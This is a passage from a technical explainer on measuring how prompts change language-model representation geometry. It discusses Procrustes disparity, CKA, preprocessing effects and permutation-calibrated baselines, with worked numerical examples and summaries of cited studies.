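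To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted directions of variation from BERT's last layer, starting with those that varied least. After each deletion, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the sentiment of sentences from what was left. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance from the original representation exceeded the distance between two models with different starting points. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

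| Score | Directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Procrustes therefore detected the damage much sooner than CKA, but only after the probe had lost a third of its advantage over guessing.

The main benchmark combines both requirements in one number. For each collection of representations, the researchers used the most accurate one as the reference. They then computed the rank correlation between the other representations' distances from the reference and their gaps in accuracy relative to it. The unit-size residual, the disparity and the angle all give the same ranks, so the Procrustes results apply to all three.

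| What varied | Measure of function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, layer | Probe for question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Starting point, layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Starting point, deleted directions | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed for fine-tuning | Test that penalises reliance on shared words | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
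| Random seeds for all training | Test with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Random seeds for all training | Test with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes came first or second in every row, and its average correlation of 0.58 was the highest of the three. The correlations depended heavily on what varied. Depth strongly affects both accuracy and distance, so a score could do well in the first two rows by tracking depth alone. The last three rows are a harder test because the models share a design and differ only in random choices made during training. The correlation for Procrustes in those rows ranged from moderate to almost zero. In a similar test on 100 image networks, it averaged 0.06.

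None of these tests varied the prompt. The equivalent experiment would be to run one model with many prompts and check whether each prompt's disparity from the best prompt predicts its loss of accuracy. Kirsanov and colleagues found that accuracy can vary widely while categories stay almost equally separable. This suggests that the correlation might be low, although they measured separability, not Procrustes distance.

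### What shape implies about linear decoding

Shape does put limits on one kind of function. As mentioned earlier, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that linear decoders give similar outputs. To derive this result in their work on decodable information, Harvey and colleagues begin with a target $z$, which lists one number per item, such as 1 for each joyful story and −1 for each sad one. For a centred table $X$, they choose the decoder weights $w$ that maximise

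$$\frac{1}{n} z^\top X w - \frac{b}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term rewards agreement between the decoder's output, $Xw$, and the target, and $b$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w = X^\top z/(nb)$, so the output is $XX^\top z/(nb)$. It depends only on the inner products between items, which is why a rotation has no effect on it. If $b$ is chosen to remove differences in overall size, the output becomes

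$$Xw = \hat{K}z, \qquad \hat{K} = \frac{XX^\top}{\lVert X \rVert^2}$$

Now average over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The expected squared difference between the decoders' outputs under prompts A and B is $D = \lVert \hat{K}_A - \hat{K}_B \rVert^2$. In terms of shape similarity and disparity, the bounds that Harvey and colleagues prove are

$$\frac{4(1-s)^2}{\rho} \leq D \leq \frac{4M^2}{\rho}$$

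where $\rho$ is the participation ratio of $\hat{K}_A - \hat{K}_B$, calculated from the absolute values of its eigenvalues. It measures how many directions the difference is spread over. Since $\rho$ is always at least 2, $D$ can't exceed $2M^2$.

In the number study described earlier, nine centred items span at most eight directions, so the average squared size of a decoder's output is at least 1/8. If the reported 0.010 is a true disparity, $D$ is at most 0.02, or 16% of that minimum. A newly trained linear decoder would on average give similar outputs for any two of the tasks.

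The guarantee weakens as the number of directions grows. If the items vary equally along 100 directions, the average squared output is only 0.01, so a limit of 0.02 on the difference rules out very little.

A large disparity doesn't imply a large change in average decoding, either. Suppose one direction holds half of the variance and 100 others share the rest equally. If a prompt preserves the items' positions along the first direction and replaces their positions along the others with unrelated ones, the disparity is 0.75. But $D$ is about 2% of the average squared output, because the penalty on weights makes the decoders' outputs depend mostly on the high-variance direction.

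The average over targets can also hide the loss of the one property a researcher cares about. In the earlier example where the two travel concepts traded places, $D$ is 12% of the average squared output, but a decoder for the original moods goes from a useful output to zero. A researcher who wants to know whether mood survives a change of prompt should use mood as the target. Harvey and colleagues suggest fixed targets for comparisons that test a specific hypothesis.

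In comparisons between prompts, the most important assumption is that each table gets its own decoder. After the quarter turn in the first example of this section, $D$ is 0 because a new decoder can find topic in its new direction. But the model's later layer keeps its old weights, so it reads mood. A small disparity can therefore be evidence about what information is available to a new linear decoder, averaged over possible targets. Showing that the model uses the information in the same way requires evidence from its behaviour or from interventions, such as replacing hidden states as described above.

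### Structure inferred from judgments

Another approach is to infer a model's conceptual structure from its answers, as psychologists do with people. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, used 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They estimated the similarities between these 30 concepts from three tasks:

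- listing the features of each concept and checking which concepts have each feature
- choosing which of two concepts is more similar to a third
- rating the similarity of each pair from 1 to 7

The researchers placed the concepts in a low-dimensional space for each task and compared these arrangements by squared Procrustes correlation. Under the usual definition, this is $s^2 = 1 - M^2$, so a value of 1 means identical shapes.

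| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and ratings | 0.84 | Below 0.5 |
| Choices and ratings | 0.72 | Below 0.5 |

The human results agreed well with each other, even though the feature data came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the rest from English speakers in the United States. The disagreement among the results from GPT-3, a model since surpassed by newer ones, came mainly from its ratings. Its features and choices agreed with each other as well as people's choices and ratings did. Some of the human agreement probably reflects how easily tools and animals can be told apart, because the choices and ratings showed little structure within either category.

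Suresh and colleagues suggest that language models may lack a stable conceptual core and may reorganise their internal representations when the task changes. Their results are consistent with that, but also with a model that has a stable internal structure and uses rating scales badly. They single out one comparison with GPT-3's hidden vectors, which gives a squared correlation of 0.66 with the feature-based structure. This comparison can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't compare hidden vectors between tasks.

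A model's judgments do contain some information about its own geometry. In a study of eight models, Schiekiera and colleagues used similarities inferred from behaviour to predict hidden-state similarities for held-out words. Forced choices were especially useful, and improved the predictions beyond what other word representations and the consensus of other models provided.

*Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) applied Procrustes analysis to judgments made under different instructions. People and two Gemma 2 models judged which of two items was more similar to a third, either in kind or in size. The 46 items were all roughly spherical and included plants and artefacts. Each question had opposite correct answers for kind and size. The researchers tried to direct the models' judgments with prompts and with several methods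 that edit hidden states. For each method, they fitted a two-dimensional map to at least 2,500 judgments and compared it with the map from people's judgments.

With a prompt that mentioned neither kind nor size, the model's map had a squared Procrustes correlation of 0.50 with people's map for kind and 0.02 with their map for size. Prompts that specified the property produced more accurate judgments than editing hidden states did. But even when the judgments were accurate, no method produced a map that matched people's well, and the match was especially poor for size.

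Alignment with people's maps also did not always rise with accuracy. In the 27-billion-parameter model, two of the editing methods were about equally accurate, but their squared correlations with people's maps were 0.441 and 0.095. The second method was less accurate in the 9-billion-parameter model, but its squared correlation there was higher, at 0.295.

Studdiford and colleagues suggest that people can't completely ignore kind when they judge size, whereas a well-prompted model can. They did not test this explanation, but an example shows how it could work. Suppose people's map for size puts four items at (±2, ±1.9), with size on the first axis and kind on the second. Items of the same size but different kinds are 3.8 apart, and items of the same kind but different sizes are 4 apart, so every choice about size is still correct. A model that ignored kind would put the items at (±2, 0) and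 make the same choices, but the squared Procrustes correlation between the two maps would be only 0.53. In this example, interference from kind can't lower the correlation below 0.5 without causing errors, so a much lower correlation would need another cause, such as different spacing between the sizes.

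## When a change is rescaling and when it is reorganisation

The two maps in the last example differ along only one axis, which people's judgments preserve and the model's flatten completely. A prompt could similarly stretch or squeeze one dimension of the hidden states and leave the others unchanged. Such a change is neither a uniform rescaling nor a reshuffling of concepts, so we need an exact criterion to classify it.

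### Comparing the ratios

Let $d^A_{ij}$ be the distance between items $i$ and $j$ under the first prompt and $d^B_{ij}$ their distance under the second. Each pair then has a ratio of new to old distance:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{d^B_{ij}}{d^A_{ij}}$$

The change is a rescaling if and only if $r_{ij}$ is the same for every pair. If that common ratio is 1, the prompt has at most shifted, rotated or reflected the items. If any two ratios differ, the change is a reorganisation, even if most distances grew or shrank together.

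A change in average distance can't show whether the concepts were rescaled or reorganised. The table below shows four changes to the concepts at (±2, ±1), with topic on the first axis and mood on the second.

| Change | Ratio of average distances | Range of $r_{ij}$ | $M^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half turn | 1.00 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Travel concepts trade places | 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.12 | 0.36 |
| All coordinates grow by 30% | 1.30 | 1.30 to 1.30 | 0 |
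| Mood axis doubles | 1.30 | 1 to 2 | 0.10 |

The last two changes have the same effect on the average, but only one is a rescaling. Doubling the mood axis doubles the distance between stories that differ only in mood, but doesn't change the distance between stories that differ only in topic.

The ratio of sizes, $\lVert X_B \rVert / \lVert X_A \rVert$, has the same weakness because it also compares averages. For centred tables, the squared distances over all pairs add up to $n\lVert X \rVert^2$, so the size ratio is the ratio of the root-mean-square distances.

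The table also shows that $M^2$ doesn't measure how unequal the ratios are. Swapping the two travel concepts changes no distance by more than 12%, but it produces a much larger disparity than doubling the mood axis. Mood contributes little to the long distances between topics, so scrambling it hardly affects them. However, the old mood positions no longer predict the new ones, and Procrustes alignment penalises that heavily.

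### What a nonzero residual leaves open

A disparity above zero proves that the ratios differ, but very different changes can produce the same score:

| Change to the four concepts | Range of $r_{ij}$ | Size ratio | Fitted scale | $M^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood axis doubles | 1 to 2 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Mood axis shrinks to 2/7 of its length | 0.29 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Third coordinate becomes 0.75 for joyful career and sad travel, −0.75 for the others | 1 to 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

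The prompt strengthens mood in the first row and weakens it in the second. In the third, it adds a distinction unrelated to either topic or mood. Readers could not tell these changes apart from $M^2 = 0.10$ alone.

The fitted scale is also below the size ratio in every row. The first row shows why. Doubling the mood axis moves the concepts to (±2, ±2), so $\lVert X_A \rVert^2 = 20$, $\lVert X_B \rVert^2 = 32$ and

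$$X_A^\top X_B = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = 16 + 8 = 24$$

The shape similarity is $s = 24/\sqrt{20 \times 32} = 0.949$, which gives $M^2 = 0.10$. The true size ratio is $\sqrt{32/20} = 1.26$, but the fitted scale is only $24/20 = 1.20$. In general,

$$c = \frac{N}{\lVert X_A \rVert^2} = \frac{N}{\lVert X_A \rVert \lVert X_B \rVert} \times \frac{\lVert X_B \rVert}{\lVert X_A \rVert} = s \times \frac{\lVert X_B \rVert}{\lVert X_A \rVert}$$

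The slope of an ordinary regression line behaves in the same way, because it equals the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations. When two sets of points match only partly, pulling the fitted points towards their average reduces the squared error. This is sensible for prediction, but it makes a poor fit look like a contraction.

Reading the fitted scale as a change in size can lead to contradictions. When the two travel concepts trade places, the arrangement keeps its size and $s$ is 0.8, so the fitted scale is 0.8 in both directions. On that reading, each arrangement is 20% smaller than the other. The same error could distort a comparison of layers. If $s$ fell from 0.99 in an early layer to 0.70 in a late one and the arrangement kept its size in both, the fitted scale would also fall from 0.99 to 0.70, and a researcher could mistake the greater change in shape for shrinkage.

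Calculating the size ratio directly from the two centred tables avoids the problem. If a paper gives only $c$ and $s$, a reader can calculate the ratio as $c/s$.

### Is unequal stretching a reorganisation?

Doubling the mood axis is a reorganisation by the ratio criterion, but it could also reasonably be called a change of emphasis. The joyful stories are still together on one side, the order along each axis is the same, and dividing the second coordinate by 2 undoes the change.

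The concepts' neighbours don't have to change either. If the mood axis grows by only 50%, the three different distances between concepts go from 2, 4 and 4.47 to 3, 4 and 5. Their order is unchanged, so a rank correlation between the two distance matrices is exactly 1, although $M^2$ is 0.03. If the axis doubles instead, the joyful career story is 4 from both the sad career story and the joyful travel story. With any further stretching, the joyful travel story becomes its nearest neighbour. The geometry changes smoothly, so where to draw the line between emphasis and reorganisation has to depend on the purpose of the comparison. For a study of which concepts a model groups together, the change of nearest neighbour is an obvious place to draw it.

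The relational view could classify the stretch as either rescaling or reorganisation. Hu and colleagues used two measures as evidence of shared structure: canonical correlations, which are insensitive to the stretch, and Procrustes disparity, which is sensitive to it. A defender of the view would need to say whether "relations" means the ratios of distances or only the order and direction of differences.

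On the reorganisation view, the stretch is a change of structure, and it is the sort of change one would expect from a question about emotion. A sceptic would ask whether any later layer reads the stretched direction. Xu, in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, tested whether a layer's distances line up more closely with the directions the output layer reads than with random sets of directions of the same size. They did at intermediate layers across ten models, to a degree that depended on model size. This makes it more plausible that stretching affects predictions, but Xu didn't vary the prompt.

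Fitting an unrestricted linear map can separate stretching from changes in which concepts trade places. The map removes the whole residual for the doubled mood axis but leaves 20% of the variance unexplained for the travel concepts, because no linear rule turns their old mood positions into the new ones. With hidden states, the researcher has to test the map on new items, as Cheng and Kriegeskorte did.

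Stretching can do harm even when a linear map fits well. Maystre and colleagues trained embeddings of films on ratings from successive six-month periods and aligned the later versions with an earlier one. For 5,000 popular films, they checked how well each method recovered the 100 most similar films. Rotation did better than an unrestricted linear map, both on this test and when classifiers trained on the earlier version were used to predict genres. They suggest that rotation recovered the similar films best because it preserves the geometry exactly. These were separately trained recommender models, not one language model under two prompts, but the result shows that allowing stretching can make aligned embeddings less useful in practice.

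### How preprocessing decides the answer

Researchers usually transform hidden states before comparing them, and this can create or remove a reorganisation. For example, the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), whose cosine similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$. The Euclidean distance between them is $\sqrt{2}$ both before and after.

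Suppose a prompt adds (3, 3) to each of the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Before the shift, the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) from (0, 1) to each of the other two is 1. After it, the distances are 0.04 and 0.0015, so their ratio has gone from 1 to about 26. A researcher who compared cosine distances without centring the vectors could therefore report a reorganisation when the prompt had only shifted every vector by the same amount.

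Centring each table by subtracting its own average removes the shift and prevents this error. Subtracting one average computed over both prompts leaves half of the shift in each table, in opposite directions, so it does not prevent the error.

**Unit-length vectors.** Dividing a whole centred table by its norm removes only its overall size, but dividing each vector by its own length rescales each item separately and removes all differences in length. Doing this before centring can again make a plain shift look like a reorganisation. The table below shows the effect when a prompt shifts the four concepts by (10, 0).

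| Pair | Raw distance, before and after the shift | Unit-length distance before | Unit-length distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyful career and sad career | 2 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Joyful travel and sad travel | 2 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Joyful career and joyful travel | 4 | 1.79 | 0.04 |

The shift runs along the topic axis, so afterwards topic mainly affects the lengths of the vectors, and dividing by length removes almost all of the difference between topics. The joyful career story gets a new nearest neighbour, and the disparity rises from 0 to 0.79. If the researcher centres each table before dividing by length, the disparity stays at 0.

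Hu and colleagues scaled their number vectors to length 1, so their low disparity describes only the vectors' directions. It does not show whether a task made some numbers' vectors longer than others.

Standardising each dimension, by dividing its column by the column's standard deviation, can erase a real reorganisation. In the stretched example, it turns both tables into the same four points, (±1, ±1), and the disparity falls from 0.10 to 0.

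**The model's own normalisation.** Transformers also normalise vectors internally. In Llama and Qwen models, each attention or feed-forward step reads a normalised copy of the hidden state $x$:

$$\mathrm{norm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}}$$

The division sets the root-mean-square size of the entries to 1. The learned vector $g$ then multiplies each dimension by its own factor ($\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication). Older models such as OPT use layer normalisation, which first subtracts the mean of the vector's $d$ entries, whereas centring a table subtracts means taken across items.

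Apart from $g$, this step has the same effect as scaling vectors to unit length. The table above therefore also shows how a shift can change the distances between the vectors the next block receives, even when the raw distances stay the same. Because $g$ stretches dimensions unequally, the normalised vectors can have a different shape from the raw ones even without a shift.

Normalisation does not generally remove the scale factor that Procrustes alignment fits, because it cancels changes in length measured from the origin, whereas Procrustes scaling changes distances from the average of the items. Suppose that average is (10, 0) and a prompt moves every item twice as far from it in the same direction. After unit-length scaling, the distance between the two career stories still grows from 0.17 to 0.28.

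Raw and normalised hidden states are both reasonable to compare. Later blocks take the normalised vectors as input and add their outputs to the raw ones. A claim about the next block's input should therefore use the normalised vectors, with $g$ included.

### Why a removed component can still affect the output

A model can still respond to the differences that alignment removes, as the models in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's interventions did to shifts.

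The length of a hidden state can matter even though each block normalises its input, because the block adds its output to the unnormalised hidden state. The same addition turns a longer vector less. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a hidden state of length 10 by 5.7 degrees, but one of length 20 by only 2.9 degrees.

The output layer multiplies the final normalised vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for each token. Doubling that vector would double every score. The tokens would keep the same ranking, but a token that had been three times as likely as another would become nine times as likely.

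Rotation raises a similar problem. *PRISM* (Lin and Sun, 2026) compares an original model with compressed or fine-tuned variants and derives an upper limit on how much their prediction errors can differ. Rotating a variant's vectors to fit the original's makes the vectors agree better. But the variant's output layer is still fitted to the unrotated vectors, so the rotation adds a separate term to the limit for the mismatch between output layers. In its main results, *PRISM* therefore leaves the vectors in their original coordinates. The same reasoning applies to prompts, which don't change the output layer.

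*The Geometric Alignment Tax* (Raju, 2026) makes the stronger claim that drift of the whole arrangement disrupts the predictions of biological models. The evidence comes from Evo 2, a model of DNA. When 1% of the letters in a sequence were changed, its top prediction stayed the same at about 85% of positions. When the input was the reverse complement, the sequence of the opposite DNA strand, the prediction stayed the same at about 28%. This is weak evidence about rotation, because the opposite strand has different letters in a different order, so even a perfect model should make different predictions. Alignment also removed only about a quarter of the difference between the vectors.

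### Separating size from shape in practice

Lin and Sun's upper limit contains an exact split into size and shape. Let $Z_T$ and $Z_P$ hold the vectors that the output layers of the original model and the variant read, with root-mean-square lengths $\rho_T$ and $\rho_P$. For any rotation $W$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert Z_T - Z_P W \rVert^2 = \underbrace{(\rho_T - \rho_P)^2}_{\text{scale}} + \underbrace{2\rho_T\rho_P(1 - \Omega)}_{\text{shape}}$$

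Here $\Omega$ is the inner product of $Z_T$ and $Z_P W$ divided by the product of their sizes. If the tables are centred and $W$ is the best rotation, $\Omega$ equals $s$, and the two terms are the size and shape parts of the earlier four-part split, each divided by $n$. But Lin and Sun don't centre the tables, and in their main results $W$ is the identity, so their "shape" term includes rotation and can include shifts.

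| Variant and test material | Change in length | $\Omega$ | Scale term | Shape term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B compressed to about 2 bits per weight, exam questions | +4.9 | 0.775 | 24 | About 9,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on factual questions, trivia | +6 | 0.76 | 35 | About 10,000 |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on questions about social bias, reading comprehension | −11.0 | 0.9985 | 121 | About 240 |

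The scale term is usually far smaller, partly because the formula squares the difference in length. A 10% increase in length contributes just $0.01\rho_T^2$, as much as a fall in $\Omega$ from 1 to 0.9955. A small scale term can therefore correspond to a noticeable change in length, and squaring also removes the direction of that change. Lin and Sun avoid both problems by reporting the two lengths themselves. For example, fine-tuning Llama on the factual questions lengthened the vectors on all five benchmarks, while fine-tuning it on the bias questions shortened them on two.

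Skipping centring can also make shapes look more similar than they are. In the stretched example, $\Omega$ is 0.949 when both tables are centred. If the average under both prompts is (10, 0) and is left in, $\Omega$ rises to 0.995 because the shared average dominates both tables.

The combined limit is very loose. For the compressed Llama model in the first row, it allows the prediction error to change by 268, but the actual change was 0.37. The limit is more useful for ranking compressed variants by how much their error changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.875. CKA did about as well, at 0.899, so the evidence supports using the split to describe what changed, but does not show that it predicts damage better than CKA.

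Raju measures how the vectors of protein and DNA models change when the input sequence changes. The method centres both sets of vectors, finds the best rotation and fits a scale factor. It then reports the remaining error per item, and the ratio of that error to the error before alignment. Raju's stated practice is to report the scale factor beside every Procrustes result, so that readers can spot cases in which the vectors mainly grew or shrank. This is a good rule, but the paper's table of error ratios for different models omits the factors. The factors would also need correcting, because a fitted scale understates the size ratio when the shapes differ.

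Overall magnitude does not affect the error after alignment, but it does affect the error ratio, contrary to Raju's description. Comparing the four original concepts with the stretched version gives a ratio of 0.71. If the stretched version also becomes ten times as large, the ratio drops to 0.03, although $M^2$ is still 0.10. A low ratio, which Raju interprets as the rotation of a stable structure, can therefore also come from a large change in size.

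One of Raju's experiments shows why absolute size matters too. DNABERT-2, another DNA model, learned through fine-tuning to give each sequence and its reverse complement the same vector. The cosine distance between the two fell from 0.041 to 0.000, but the reported Procrustes disparity between the two tables of vectors rose from 0.761 to 1.454. Raju concludes that the model flattened its representations. If so, dividing each table by its size would magnify any remaining differences, and the disparity could rise even as the vectors became almost identical. The ratio of the tables' sizes might not reveal this, since both could have shrunk equally, so a reader would need each table's size before and after fine-tuning.

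The value of 1.454 can't be $M^2$, which never exceeds 1. It is probably the unit-size residual, $2(1-s)$. If so, $M^2$ rose from 0.62 to 0.93, an increase of 50%, whereas the paper reports 91%. Readers therefore need the formula to judge the size of the effect.

### What a paper should report

To support a claim that a prompt rescaled or reorganised a set of concepts, a paper should report:

- every preprocessing step in order, and whether the vectors come from before or after the model's own normalisation
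- the size of each centred table and the ratio between them, calculated directly and not from the fitted scale
- $M^2$ or $s$, with its formula
- the spread of the distance ratios $r_{ij}$, for example their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles
- the error that remains on new items after an unrestricted linear fit, if the paper describes the change as one of emphasis
- the shift and rotation parts, if the paper draws conclusions about the model's output

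For the doubled mood axis, such a report would give a size ratio of 1.26, an $M^2$ of 0.10, distance ratios from 1 to 2, and no error after a linear fit. A reader could then see that one direction had stretched and the rest of the arrangement had stayed the same, whether the paper called the change rescaling or reorganisation.

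## How large a residual must be to mean anything

An $M^2$ of 0.10 is easy to interpret for four points in a plane. But in 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated sets of about 840 random points would get the same score, because a rotation has many more ways to fit them. A residual therefore means little unless researchers also know the scores they would get from unrelated sets of vectors and from rewording the prompt alone.

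### An early warning from psychometrics

Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1960s. Factor analysis summarises many test scores with a few underlying factors, and a researcher can rotate them without changing how well they fit the data. In *The Procrustes program* (1962), Hurley and Cattell described a computer program that rotated the factors towards a pattern the researcher had predicted. They named it after Procrustes as a warning, because such a program can make almost any data seem to fit almost any hypothesis.

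The psychologist J. P. Guilford divided intelligence into more than a hundred separate abilities, and rotations towards his predicted patterns appeared to confirm them. In 1973, Horn and Knapp applied the same kind of rotation to randomly generated hypotheses and found comparable support.

In a comparison of two prompts, both tables come from the model, so neither is an invented target. But a rotation in thousands of dimensions can produce a good fit between tables that have nothing in common.

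### Why unrelated points align well

Suppose every entry in two tables is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. The squared distance between two items in the same table is then a sum of $d$ independent terms, one per dimension, and it varies little relative to its average when $d$ is large. In 4,096 dimensions, the distances within each table typically differ from their average by about 1%. The points in each table are therefore nearly equidistant, so the two tables align well however their items are paired.

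The inner products show how well. If the entries have variance $1/d$, each vector has a length of about 1, and different vectors are nearly perpendicular. Ignoring the small effect of centring,

$$K_A = I + E_A, \qquad K_B = I + E_B$$

where the entries of $E_A$ and $E_B$ are random errors with a mean square of about $1/d$.

Because the residual depends only on these inner products, their matrix square roots can replace the tables: $K_A^{1/2} \approx I + \tfrac{1}{2}E_A$ and $K_B^{1/2} \approx I + \tfrac{1}{2}E_B$. To first order, no rotation can bring these two closer together, because their product is symmetric and its eigenvalues are all positive. What remains is half the difference between the errors:

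$$R \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert E_A - E_B \rVert^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{4} \times n^2 \times \frac{2}{d} = \frac{n^2}{2d}$$

The squared size of each table is about $n$, and for nearly identical shapes the disparity is the residual divided by that size. Hence

$$M^2 \approx \frac{n}{2d}$$

For 50 items in 4,096 dimensions, pure noise gives a residual of about 0.006. Finding that value after changing a prompt is therefore not evidence that the model preserved its concepts almost perfectly.

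The formula is a first-order result for $n$ much smaller than $d$. For large tables, random matrix theory gives the more exact $s = 1 - n/(4d)$, which holds up to $n = d$. When the items far outnumber the dimensions, $s$ is about $0.85\sqrt{d/n}$. The corresponding value of CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. The table below applies these formulas to unrelated Gaussian tables in 4,096 dimensions.

| Items | $s$ | $M^2$ | CKA |
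|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9995 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| 50 | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 1,920 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| 4,096 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 40,960 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.09 |

Even with ten items per dimension, unrelated tables have a shape similarity of 0.27. CKA falls faster as the number of items per dimension grows, because it gives less weight to the many small chance correlations.

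Real hidden states have different baselines because their variance is uneven. If a few directions hold most of the variance, the vectors behave as though they had far fewer dimensions. For Gaussian vectors, the participation ratio of the variances replaces $d$ in the formula, provided it is much larger than $n$. With a participation ratio of 100, nine unrelated items would have a disparity of about 0.04 instead of 0.001. Real vectors also form clusters and contain extreme values, so the formula is only a guide, and the baseline has to be computed from the vectors themselves. The number study's disparity of 0.010 can be interpreted only because Hu and colleagues also shuffled the numbers.

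### How too few items hide a change

A small number of items can also make a large change look trivial. Suppose half of each item's variance is the same under both prompts and the other half is unrelated. With unlimited items, $s$ would be 0.5 and $M^2$ would be 0.75. With 50 items in 4,096 dimensions, the same argument as above gives

$$M^2 \approx (1 - 0.5^2) \times \frac{50}{2 \times 4096} \approx 0.0046$$

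The prompt has replaced half of the variance, but the disparity is less than 0.005. Unrelated tables would have a disparity of 0.0061, and dividing by that baseline recovers the true value of 0.75. The recovery is exact only because the variance in this example is spread evenly, but the example shows why the ratio to a baseline can be more informative than the raw score.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove a similar result for CKA in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. With a fixed number of items, CKA tends to 1 as the number of dimensions grows, even when its true value, which it would approach with unlimited items, is much lower.

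This is an error only if the items stand for a larger set. If a researcher cares only about the numbers 1 to 9, their disparity is exact, and a baseline is needed only to interpret it. Fifty nouns usually stand for a much larger vocabulary, so their disparity is an estimate biased towards similarity.

When there are few items, the rotation overfits because it can fit chance correlations between the tables. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues analyse this bias in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) and prove an upper limit on the error in the squared distance per dimension, which is roughly proportional to $d/\sqrt{n}$. Halving this limit takes four times as many items, and so does keeping it constant when the number of dimensions doubles.

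They also construct a case in which the usual estimate overstates similarity. Two networks respond to each input with independent random values of +1 or −1, so their true shape similarity is 0, but the estimate is about $0.85\sqrt{d/n}$. Bringing this false similarity below 0.1 would take about 72 items per dimension, or 295,000 items in 4,096 dimensions. The result assumes that items far outnumber dimensions. Most prompt studies have more dimensions than items, and the table above suggests that their false similarity could be much higher.

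The bias arises in the sum of singular values. Since singular values can't be negative, chance correlations tend to add to the sum instead of cancelling out. Sums of their even powers, such as squares and fourth powers, are easier to estimate because multiplying measurements from different items makes the chance errors cancel on average. Pospisil and colleagues combine these estimates to approximate the sum of the singular values themselves. The user sets a limit on the bias, and a stricter limit makes the result vary more from sample to sample.

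They tested the method on recordings from the visual cortex of mice, using the 80 neurons with the clearest signals in each recording.

| Comparison | True similarity | Usual estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 40 neurons, each shown 400 different images | 0 | Too high | Close to 0 |
| The same 40 neurons, shown the same 400 images twice | 1 | Close to 1 | Too low, with a very wide confidence interval |
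| Two groups of 40 neurons, both shown the same 400 images | Unknown | Higher than the new estimate | About 0.5, with an interval covering nearly the whole range |

With about 2,800 images, the interval for two groups of neurons narrowed to roughly 0.25 to 0.75. The new estimator is therefore most useful for showing that an apparent similarity might be false. Its variance grows with the number of dimensions, so it may not help much with 50 words in 4,096 dimensions.

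Language models give the same hidden states for the same input under the same settings, which removes one source of noise. But Pospisil and colleagues found the bias in artificial networks too. They compared 100 units from each of two image networks, using 432,064 images to establish the true similarity. With small samples of images, the usual estimate was up to three times too high.

The amount of bias also depended on which units were picked. It tended to be larger when fewer directions dominated (its correlation with effective dimension was about −0.3), whereas the Gaussian formula would suggest the opposite. The formula assumes an even spread across dimensions, but these representations had an effective dimension of only about 1.25 to 2. This is a good reason to measure a baseline instead of calculating one.

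### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues measure the baseline by breaking the pairing between items. Their method works for any similarity score. For the Procrustes score $s$, it has five steps:

1. Choose a false-positive rate $\alpha$, such as 0.05, and compute the observed similarity, $s_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Put the rows of one table in random order, leave the other table alone, and compute the similarity again with a new alignment. Repeat this $K$ times.
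3. Sort the observed score and the $K$ shuffled scores from lowest to highest. The score at position $(1-\alpha)(K+1)$, rounded up, is the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the observed one, add 1, and divide by $K+1$. The result is the p-value.
5. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

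$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

In the example with 50 items and half of the variance replaced, the raw similarity is 0.998, but the calibrated similarity is about 0.2. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. In their tests, the threshold stabilized after about 50 shuffles and the calibrated score after 100 to 200.

The shuffling test assumes that any pairing would be equally likely if the tables were unrelated. This assumption can fail when the items form groups, and the remedy is to shuffle only in ways that keep the groups intact. Shuffling all 1,920 of Cheng and Kriegeskorte's stories together would destroy the match in topic, emotion and individual story. Shuffling within each topic keeps the topics matched, so a score that still beats the baseline must reflect something else that the two conditions share.

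Gröger and colleagues tested unrelated random tables with 128 to 4,096 items and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. Raw CKA scores rose as the number of dimensions grew relative to the number of items. After calibration, the scores stayed at 0, and the false positive rate did not exceed the chosen 5%.

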